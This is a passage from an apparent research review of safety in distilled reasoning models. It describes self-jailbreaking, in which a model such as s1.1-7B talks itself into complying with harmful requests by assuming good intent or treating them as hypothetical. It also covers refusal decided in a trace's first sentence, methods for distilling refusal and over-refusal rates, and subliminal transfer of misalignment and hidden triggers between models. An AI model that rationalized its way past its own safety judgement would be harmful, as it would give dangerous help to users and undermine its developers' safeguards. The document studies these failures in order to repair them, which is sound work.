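To see what happens inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach looked for two directions in the activations of its starting model. One tracks the model's tendency to comply, and the other tracks its assessment of how harmful the request is. They found the compliance direction by giving the model opposite standing instructions, such as to always help or always decline, and comparing the activations. They did the same for the harm direction, using instructions that made the model call requests safe or unsafe.

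Then they followed 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking through the trace. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote an excuse, they kept the preceding text the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse. The table shows the average change across the sentence, in arbitrary units.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| with an excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
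| rewritten without one | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Excuses lowered perceived harm and raised compliance, while the rewritten sentences changed neither. Assuming the user meant well lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, by 4.4.

These effects are clear, but they appear in internal measures, not in how often the model complied in the end. A sentence such as "maybe it's for a story" also makes the text read as less harmful, so a measure of perceived harm would probably fall at that point even if the sentence didn't affect whether the model complied.

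Two other experiments test behavior more directly. In the first, Yong and Bach increased s1.1-7B's activations along the harm direction just after an excuse. The model gave a usable outline in about 90% of cases without this change, and it refused more often as the increase grew larger. In the second, they appended excuses written by s1.1-7B to harmful requests and gave the result to ordinary instruct models. The excuses got past the safety training of s1.1-7B's starting model and of models from another family, so the text itself evidently contributes to compliance.

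Self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation. It appeared in roughly 20–60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so many harmful answers came without it. Yong and Bach also limited each trace to 500 tokens, and some models might have responded differently with a higher limit.

Part of the change in s1.1-7B appears before the trace begins. At the last token of the prompt, the model already scored strongly positive on compliance, while its starting model scored strongly negative. Cao and colleagues found probe readings shifting near the same point. The excuses may therefore work mainly because training has already made the model more likely to comply. A version of s1.1-7B trained with some added safety examples still wrote excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused in those cases.

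The source of the excuses is also unclear. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the model did not copy them word for word. Self-jailbreaking also appeared in a model trained with RL alone, so it isn't specific to distillation. Reasoning training may reward persistence, and a model that has learned to try another approach when it gets stuck may treat its own objection to a request as another obstacle. No one seems to have tested this directly.

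### Decisions made in the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, for one student distilled from R1, the decision whether to comply often came almost immediately in the reasoning trace. If a student weighs a request as it reasons, that decision should develop over the trace.

The first experiment tested whether the reasoning trace affects the answer. For each request, four reasoning models each wrote five traces, then five answers following each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed with each other much more than answers that followed different ones. In gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model, the trace almost completely determined the outcome.

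They then looked for the point in the trace where the model decides whether to refuse. They drew 32 requests for the 8B R1 student and 32 for gpt-oss-20b, all of which the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the trace. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. If all ten endings agree, the text up to that point has determined whether the model refuses or answers.

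The R1 student's endings came to agree early in the trace, often after the first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b's came to agree gradually.

Small differences in the first sentence of a trace could decide whether a student refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues took a request for instruction in identity theft with stolen credit cards, started the trace with different first sentences, and had two R1 students complete it 15 times each. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, where 0 is a refusal.

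| First sentence of the trace | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| wonders how someone might commit identity theft | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| wonders how someone could do it with a stolen card | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| wonders how to educate someone about it | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| notes that someone is asking how to do it | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| calls it a really concerning question | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The two openings that led to compliance present the crime as the student's own problem to solve, while the two that led most reliably to refusal describe a request from another person. This makes some sense, because a trace that starts with the student's own problem contains no request to refuse. DeepSeek's reasoning data would have given the students many examples of traces that open by taking up a problem. The third sentence doesn't fit this pattern well, since it also begins with "I'm trying to figure out" but mostly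 led the Llama student to refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause. A student that imitates finished traces might learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it, whereas RL rewards reasoning that leads to a good result. They point out that the openings had similar effects on both R1 students, which may have inherited the same associations from their teacher.

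Other explanations fit just as well. gpt-oss-20b is larger than the R1 student and was explicitly trained to apply safety policies in its trace, and that training alone could produce gradual decisions. The openings might also have the same effect on any language model, since a text that begins with a concerning question tends to continue toward a refusal. The trace decided the outcome for all 32 requests, so the result doesn't cover requests that the student always refuses or always answers.

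Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Give the same first sentences to models with no connection to R1. If the sentences have the same effect there, the students didn't inherit it from their teacher.
- Repeat the test on R1 itself. If its decisions also hang on the first sentence, the students copied a real habit of their teacher, and distillation did not hollow out the reasoning.
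- Train two copies of one starting model to the same level in mathematics, one by distillation and one by RL, with no safety data for either. An early decision in the distilled copy alone would be good evidence that distillation is the cause.
- Distill a student from traces that weigh safety policies, as those of gpt-oss-20b do. If its decisions then develop gradually, what matters is the content of the traces more than the method of training.

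The same method could also test self-jailbreaking. If the first sentence usually determines the outcome, an excuse that appears ten sentences later justifies a decision already made, whereas if the endings still vary until the excuse appears, the excuse helps determine the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied an R1 student and Yong and Bach did their detailed work on s1.1-7B, so their results don't yet show which case is more common.

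### Which causes can apply to students built on base models

A student can forget how to refuse only if it had safety training before distillation. Forgetting can therefore help explain the losses in the 70B R1 student, s1.1-7B and the students that Budathoki and colleagues trained, because all of them started as instruct models. DeepSeek built the other five R1 students from base models, so forgetting can't explain why they comply with harmful requests. The chat-template result can't explain it either, because it concerns how much of an existing safeguard survives.

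Self-jailbreaking applies to both groups, but in different ways. In s1.1-7B, it helped undo the starting model's refusals. Yong and Bach also found it in the 7B and 8B R1 students, which had no such refusals to undo. To make excuses, a student only has to recognize that a request is harmful and be inclined to answer it. Base models already represent harmful and harmless requests differently, according to work that Cao and colleagues cite. Self-jailbreaking can explain why the R1 students note the harm in their reasoning and still help, but not a decline from an earlier, safer state.

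The same caution applies to NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which Yong and Bach compare with an instruct version of Qwen2.5. NVIDIA built its model from the 1.5B R1 student, which DeepSeek also built from a base model.

A student could learn the form of deliberation from its teacher's traces without any earlier safety training. It could copy the teacher's safety flaws in the same way, and *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) suggests it may even amplify them. For the five R1 students built on base models, though, the simplest explanation for weak refusal is still that DeepSeek's data contained few examples of it. Copied deliberation may help explain why a change of wording so easily overturns the refusals they do give.

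## Distilling refusal on purpose

Refusal transfers when the training data contains it. As few as 1,000 well-chosen examples have made the R1 students much safer, usually with a small loss in reasoning performance. But some students became easier to attack after training on a safer model's refusals. The result depends on which refusals the data contains and how closely they resemble what the student would write itself.

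### Repairing the R1 students

After testing the R1 students in Chinese, Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom retrained all six, and R1 itself, on about 50,000 examples. Some examples dealt with risky topics such as discrimination, and the rest were reasoning traces included to preserve the models' reasoning ability. They don't say who or what wrote the safe answers, so this may not be distillation in the strict sense. The table gives averages for the six students, in percent.

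| Measure | Instruct versions | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Harmful responses | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

With R1 included, identification rose by 10.7 points and refusal by 8.4. Zhang and colleagues give the rise in refusal as 18.39 points in their text, but this must be a mistake, because refusal rises from 60.54% to 68.93% in their table and no single model gained more than 13.39 points.

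The training did little harm to reasoning. Scores on LiveCodeBench fell by between 0.3 and 4.1 points, while changes ranged from −3.1 to +1.1 points on MATH-500 and from −1.8 to +5.0 on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the models on harmless requests, so some of the new refusals may be excessive caution. The safety gains may also be narrower than they look, because the training data covered two of the five areas in the safety test, discrimination and infringement of rights.

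Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, built a data set of safe reasoning traces. They started with 50,000 requests, half of them harmful, and had the 70B R1 student write five responses to each. They checked the responses with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept a request only if all five passed. They then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which have no reasoning traces.

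The first two columns of scores show the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests (StrongREJECT) and to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak).

| Student | Training data | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | none | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 7B | SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B | GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
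| Llama 8B | none | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama 8B | SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 8B | GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |

The GPT-3.5 answers made both students very safe but cut their programming scores by more than half. SafeChain did little harm to reasoning, but both students still gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the harmful requests.

SafeChain's recipe probably limited how much safety it could teach. The teacher had been distilled from R1 and responded safely to only 55.3% of the StrongREJECT requests. The filter also left few of the requests that the teacher found hard, because a teacher that responds safely to a request half the time has only a 3% chance of giving five safe responses in a row.

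*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the structure of the traces as well. R1-style traces restate the problem and then start solving it, and SafeChain's examples keep that order. The paper instead uses traces that restate the request, state in one sentence whether it is harmful, and only then refuse or carry on. Without the restatement, the students' reasoning got noticeably worse, probably because nearly all their earlier training traces had begun with one.

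The students may not have needed to learn refusal from scratch. Jiang and colleagues also inserted an empty reasoning trace, which forced the students to answer at once. With no further training, the 1.5B student's responses to StrongREJECT were 95.2% safe, up from 19.2%, and each of the other five reached 99.7%. So even the five that started from base models could already refuse, and reasoning at length evidently made them less likely to do so. Skipping the trace is a poor fix, though, because it gives up the reasoning that the students were made to do.

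### A thousand examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used one-fortieth as many examples as SafeChain and chose them much more strictly:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. Each category had a written policy on how to respond.
3. R1 received each request together with the relevant policy, and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer that applied it.
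4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.
5. They removed examples from overrepresented sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

The students trained on the requests, traces and answers but not the policies, so they had to learn to recall the rules themselves. Training an 8B student took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses on four tests and average accuracy on five reasoning tests.

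| Student | Safety, instruct version | Safety, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 → 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 → 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 → 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |

All three students became safer than the ordinary instruct versions. Across the five students that Wang, Tu and colleagues trained, safety scores rose by about 40 points on average and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. R1 was a usable teacher despite its weak refusals because it was given the rules and its outputs were strictly filtered.

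STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, so it has no examples that teach students to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The 8B student refused 0.4% of them before further training, 1.6% after training on SafeChain and 12.0% after training on STAR-1. For the 7B student, the rates were 1.2%, 0.4% and 2.4%.

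### Refusals that made students easier to attack

Training on a safer model's refusals can also make a student model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026), Max Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to a teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and trained three instruct models on its answers, without reasoning traces. They then tested the students on 3,150 other attack prompts in ten languages. The teacher itself responded harmfully to these prompts 3.1% of the time. The GSM8K columns show accuracy in mathematics, and all figures are percentages.

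| Student | Harmful: before | all answers | simple refusals only | GSM8K: before | all answers | simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Llama's rise after training on all the answers could be due to chance, but the other two rises persisted when Max Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. The rate of harmful responses also rose in larger models, by 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B.

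They suggest that three problems compounded one another. One is that many of o1-mini's answers were borderline, meaning careful and partly helpful replies to, for example, a role-play scenario or a question about a controversial period of history. A judge model classed 33% of the answers as borderline and 57% as simple refusals. A student trained on borderline answers may learn to engage with risky requests without learning where the teacher would stop. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the same danger in general terms, noting that a student's text can closely resemble its teacher's even though the two differ in what they refuse.

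Another suggestion is that the students amplified the teacher's own flaws. The evidence for this is thin because it consists mainly of o1-mini's 3.1% failure rate and studies of other kinds of bias. It would help to know whether the students failed on the same prompts as o1-mini.

The last suggestion is that the students forgot some of their safety training, and Max Zhang and colleagues cite the lower GSM8K scores in support. But Llama and Gemma lost almost the same amount in mathematics, 7.8 and 7.6 points, while Gemma's rate of harmful responses rose about twelve times as much as Llama's. The students may well have forgotten some safety training, but their mathematics scores are a poor measure of that loss.

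Removing the borderline answers made all three students safer. Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before distillation, but Gemma still gave harmful responses more than twice as often as it had then. This supports the first explanation, but the cleaned data set was also much smaller, and less training might have done less damage whatever the data contained. Training on a random subset of the original data of the same size would separate the two effects. Cleaning did not restore the lost mathematical ability. The students were also not tested on harmless requests, so it is unknown whether training only on plain refusals made them refuse those too.

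STAR-1 and this experiment differ in their students as well as their data. The R1 students were so unsafe that training on almost any consistent refusals would improve them. The three instruct models already responded safely, or at least not harmfully, to 87–95% of the attacks, so training could reduce their safety more.

### Students that reason over safety rules

STAR-1 is an example of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over safety rules before it answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied this method using seven teachers and six small instruct models as students. Each teacher wrote reasoning traces with access to the rules, Llama Guard removed the unsafe ones, and the students trained on the rest without seeing the rules. Most of the teachers were themselves distilled from R1, so the results are better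 evidence about mid-sized open teachers than about the strongest models.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. The safety gap between teacher and student didn't correlate with the teacher's size or safety, and it remained after a further stage of RL. Teacher size mattered more for the students' general ability. The strongest student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, lost 48–57% of its performance on general tests when its teacher was the 1.5B model distilled from R1. Those tests covered mathematics and broad knowledge but not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

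The training made students harder to attack. When another language model kept rewriting its attack, the training reduced the success rate from 68% to 18% for a 7B Qwen student, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1B Llama student.

The students' remaining failures were inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe response got a safe one more than half the time. They trace the unsafe responses to the starting model, because the student's next-token probabilities were closer to that model's when the student wrote an unsafe response than when it wrote a safe one. This explanation is plausible, but the difference is partly a result of the training, which taught students to write safe responses in a new way. Those responses would differ more from the starting model's even if the explanation were wrong.

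The pattern is still useful for choosing between responses. Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses and kept the one whose internal activations least resembled the starting model's. This cut attack success rates by 28–35% relative to a single response, but it also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge. The method requires generating eight times as much text and having a copy of the starting model.

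### Letting the student write its own refusals

ThinkSafe, the method that Lee, Park and colleagues propose, needs no outside teacher:

1. They take harmful and harmless requests from SafeChain and make a frozen copy of the student.
2. Before each harmful request, they add an instruction saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. The copy writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It answers the harmless requests without any added instruction.
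3. Llama Guard removes the unsafe responses.
4. The student trains on what is left, with the added instruction taken out.

The student thus learns to do unprompted what it could already do when told.

The argument for this method is that it changes the student as little as possible. Suppose a student helps with a certain harmful request 80% of the time, refuses briefly 15% of the time, and refuses with an explanation 5% of the time. Training it always to refuse has to move it some distance, and KL divergence splits that distance in two:

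KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here r is the distribution of safe responses in the training data, and p is the student's current distribution. The student already gives safe responses with probability α, which is 20% in this example. Among those responses, its distribution p⁺ is 75% brief and 25% explained.

The first term is 1.61, and no method can avoid it. The second is the extra change needed to refuse in an unfamiliar way. It is zero if the training data keeps the student's own mix of refusals, and 1.39 if an outside teacher always explains. That extra change could disturb other abilities, such as mathematics, because they depend on the same weights as refusals.

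The argument is stronger for harmless requests, where the filter accepts nearly every answer. If it accepts 98% of the student's own answers, the average accuracy of the training data can differ from the student's by at most 2 points, a limit that doesn't apply to answers from an outside teacher.

The advantage is not certain for harmful requests, because the added instruction changes how the student refuses, so its responses no longer match p⁺ exactly. Lee, Park and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe stays closer to the original student than a teacher does only if this change is smaller than the teacher's differences on harmful and harmless requests combined. The proof also covers only distance, and a student that moves a short distance can still lose something important.

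The table compares the methods' test results, all in percentages. "Harmful" is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, "refused" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and "reasoning" is the average accuracy on four tests.

| Training | R1 student, Llama 8B: harmful | refused | reasoning | Qwen3-8B: harmful | refused | reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
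| none | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

ThinkSafe preserved the R1 student's reasoning and caused few needless refusals, but STAR-1 made that student safer. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe was clearly the best of the three methods. SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Before this training, Qwen3-8B was already safer than the R1 student that generated SafeChain's data, and it evidently learned less safe behavior from that data even though the unsafe responses had been filtered out.

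The comparison is probably unfair to STAR-1. Lee, Park and colleagues used LoRA throughout their ThinkSafe tests, while Wang, Tu and colleagues trained all the weights in their work on STAR-1. After STAR-1 training, the 7B R1 student still responded harmfully to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests in the ThinkSafe tests, compared with 1.0% in Wang, Tu and colleagues' own tests. ThinkSafe may also have benefited from the use of Llama Guard both to filter its training data and to judge the results.

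Two experiments help explain why ThinkSafe works. In the first, Lee, Park and colleagues dropped the added instruction and used SafeChain's five-out-of-five rule to select among the student's ordinary responses. This didn't make Qwen3-8B any safer, because the rule kept mainly requests that the model already handled well.

The second experiment swapped data between two students of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B R1 student, so that each trained on refusals and answers the other had written. The R1 student became safer but worse at reasoning, and Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. So a teacher can be a poor match even if it isn't larger than the student. But the R1 student was the weaker reasoner, so some of Qwen's loss may come from training on worse answers.

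Lee, Park and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may not work on base models, because the student must already know how to recognize and refuse harmful requests. Most R1 students started from base models, yet the method worked on all three that they tested. The experiments with empty reasoning traces suggest that it worked because these students could already refuse when they didn't reason first.

Staying close to the student's own distribution helps only where the student already behaves well. In Pathmanathan and Huang's work, the unsafe responses were the ones closest to the starting model. A good repair has to change the student's behavior a lot on harmful requests and hardly at all on anything else.

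### A teacher steered to refuse

*SafeSteer* aims for that kind of narrow change through on-policy distillation. The teacher is a modified copy of the student:

1. Hao Li, An and colleagues compute the model's refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. They add it to the copy's activations at one layer, which makes the copy refuse everything, harmless requests included.
2. The steered copy writes refusals to the harmless instructions. At each position, they compare its probability for every token with the original model's. The 200 tokens whose probability rose most each get a vote, and the 50 with the most votes overall become the "safety tokens".
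3. The student writes its own responses to 100 harmful requests, eight for each.
4. At every position in those responses, the steered copy corrects the student's probabilities, but only for the 50 safety tokens.

The loss is the usual reverse KL, summed over the safety tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. These tokens include openings such as "Sorry" and, when the selection extends several words into a refusal, reasons such as "illegal" and "harmful". The loss therefore corrects the student where its own response goes wrong, without directly training the thousands of tokens it uses for algebra or code. This restriction also allows the use of a teacher that would be useless as a chatbot.

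The table shows average attack success rates on seven safety tests and average scores on five general ones, in percent.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 → 0.9 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 → 1.5 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 → 4.1 | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 → 3.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 |

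General ability barely changed, but the safety gains were small for both Llama models. All four models were already fairly safe, so these results don't show that SafeSteer could restore safety in a model like an R1 student. None of the general tests checks whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method also amplifies refusals the model already makes, so it won't work on purely pretrained models.

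The choice of tokens matters a great deal. When Hao Li and colleagues let the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct write the text used to choose them, the list filled with line breaks. After training on that list, the model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. In a separate test, applying the correction to the whole vocabulary lowered the same model's average score on mathematics and programming from 45.5% to 43.2%.

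On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text, can help even when the teacher is a different model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* used a 1.7B teacher with safety built into its pretraining and an ordinary student of the same size. On-policy distillation brought the student close to the teacher's resistance to attack and largely preserved the student's usefulness. Training on teacher-written text worked less well and could leave the student weaker than ordinary safety training did.

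On-policy training is slow, however. Lee, Park and colleagues needed 37.2 hours to train the smallest Qwen3 model by having a prompted copy of the model correct its text, compared with about 3 hours for ThinkSafe. The resulting safety was nearly the same, and reasoning was 1.7 points better.

### Small models with safety training from their makers

Some developers distill small models and also do their own safety training on them. A recent example is Google's Gemma 4 family, released on April 2, 2026, according to AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment of Google's public summary of the model. Google DeepMind says on the model card that it filtered child sexual abuse material, some personal information and content that breaks its safety policies out of the pretraining data. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* adds that Google then took safety measures during training, but gives little detail about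 them.

Google tested the models without external filters, so the results reflect the weights that people download. It reports few policy violations at any size, large improvements over Gemma 3 in every category of content safety, and few unjustified refusals. But the model card doesn't include violation rates, so outsiders can't compare these results with those of other small models.

Outside testing supports the claim of improvement. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for varied attacks, which succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The three models ranked in the same order in all three runs, though three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. Attacks on Gemma 4 almost never succeeded in four categories, but attempts to get misinformation worked 52.8% of the time.

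Google used distillation for Gemma 3 and probably for Gemma 4, so distillation alone can't explain why Gemma 3 was so much easier to attack. The study suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training.

Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, which are also distilled, differ greatly in safety by size. In Lee, Park and colleagues' tests before any repair, the 0.6B model responded harmfully to 66.5% of StrongREJECT requests, the 1.7B to 36.1%, the 4B to 8.3% and the 8B to 4.5%. The 8B model did much worse against jailbreaks, with a harmful response rate of 38.4% on WildJailbreak. A model family's safety at one size is therefore a poor guide to the safety of its smallest models, which are the most likely to run on a phone without an external filter.

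Distillation can also fix a specific fault in a finished small model. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) concerns LLM agents that break a rule after seeing an earlier case handled correctly. Distillation nearly eliminated the problem on new cases in every model tested, including Gemma 4 E4B, without a meaningful rise in needless refusals. In two of the models, though, the fix did not extend to kinds of cases left out of training.

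## Whether a teacher's traits pass through data that does not show them

A student model can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. If refusal passed the same way, training on a safe teacher's algebra solutions might make a student safer, even with no refusals in the data. There is little reason to expect this of the R1 students, because they started from different weights than R1 did. No published experiment has tested it directly.

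### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect in their paper *Subliminal Learning*, first released in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their design, which has three stages:

1. Take an ordinary chat model and give a copy of it a trait, for example with the system prompt "You love cats." This copy is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers, and throw out any response that refers to the trait.
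3. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining responses, then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original number experiments, the filter removed 23–38% of the data and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The preference also passed through code and reasoning traces. Misalignment passed from teacher to student as well, and one student's answer became the headline of a news report on the research, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026).

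Vo and colleagues measured the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained three teachers to mention owls every time they had to choose an animal. The students saw only digits and punctuation, yet mentioned owls in 56% of their answers, while the original model never did in 300 answers. Each student then taught a fresh copy of the original model, and this was repeated for ten generations. The last students still mentioned owls 21% of the time. Two of the three teachers were chosen because much of their output survived the filter, so these rates may be higher than usual. The last students stopped mentioning owls when the model's default system prompt was missing, but their activations still showed traces of the preference, so a test under the wrong prompt could miss an inherited trait.

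Capability can pass through number sequences too. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), training on number sequences alone raised the GPQA scores of all four students, though even a teacher with no special knowledge of the benchmark produced small gains. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students partly inherited learned skills and hidden triggers but never matched their teachers.

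Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers transmits the teacher's preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its responses, much less of the preference reached GPT-4.1 nano, which suggested that the numbers' order matters. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated random lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, these lists reproduced 40–92% of the effect. They also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which is evidence against the claim in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

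In the most important control here, Cloud and colleagues tried to pass traits through numbers from one model to a different one, and most attempts failed.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out its core in a few steps.

Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let Δ be the change that training makes to the teacher's weights. On the student's training data, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ. The matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The student's first step toward those outputs is

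student's step = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a small positive learning rate. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. It has no component toward the teacher only when the teacher's training left these particular outputs unchanged. If the teacher itself took one small gradient step to reduce some loss L, such as a measure of how little a model likes owls, then Δ points in a direction that lowers L. To first order, therefore,

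L(student after the step) ≤ L(student before the step)

This can happen without the data mentioning owls. The owl training only has to change the probabilities of some numbers, which is likely because the same weights produce the teacher's numbers and its responses about owls.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its preference for owls is a + b, and its score for a certain number is 2a − b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights by 1, which also raises the number's score by 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to raise that score. One gradient step with a learning rate η of 0.1 raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.1, so the student's preference for owls rises by 0.1.

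Now suppose a student with different starting weights scores the number as a − 2b. The same training raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.2, so the student's liking for owls falls by 0.1.

In general, two models with different starting weights have different Jacobians, Jₛ for the student and Jₜ for the teacher. The inner product becomes η (JₛΔ) · (JₜΔ), which can be positive or negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) relies on the Jacobians being identical at a shared start. The two models' outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the student learns to remove those differences too. If the models have different sizes, Δ isn't a direction the student's weights could move in.

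In experiments, a student model acquires more of its teacher's trait when both have the same starting weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared students that shared the teacher's starting weights with students that did not, and those that shared them acquired more of the trait in all sixteen trials.

The theorem covers only one small step, but real distillation takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full run. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it three spare outputs with no meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

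The student's updates pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.008. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%, so the component's small effects had evidently added up over training.

### Teachers and students with different weights

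DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base and its students from Qwen and Llama models, so the theorem gives no reason to expect R1's safety behavior to pass to them through mathematics and code that don't show it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that starting from the same model is sufficient for training to move a student toward its teacher.

Tang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a shared start is not necessary, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* had argued in August 2026 that it is. They passed on animal preferences through numbers and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, among only the students that beat every control.

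| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

All four shares are well above chance, but the effect between different models is usually tiny. Some of the larger effects appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's language ability. The effect may be weak partly because the numbers useful for transferring a trait differ between models. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that these numbers differ even between training runs of the same recipe.

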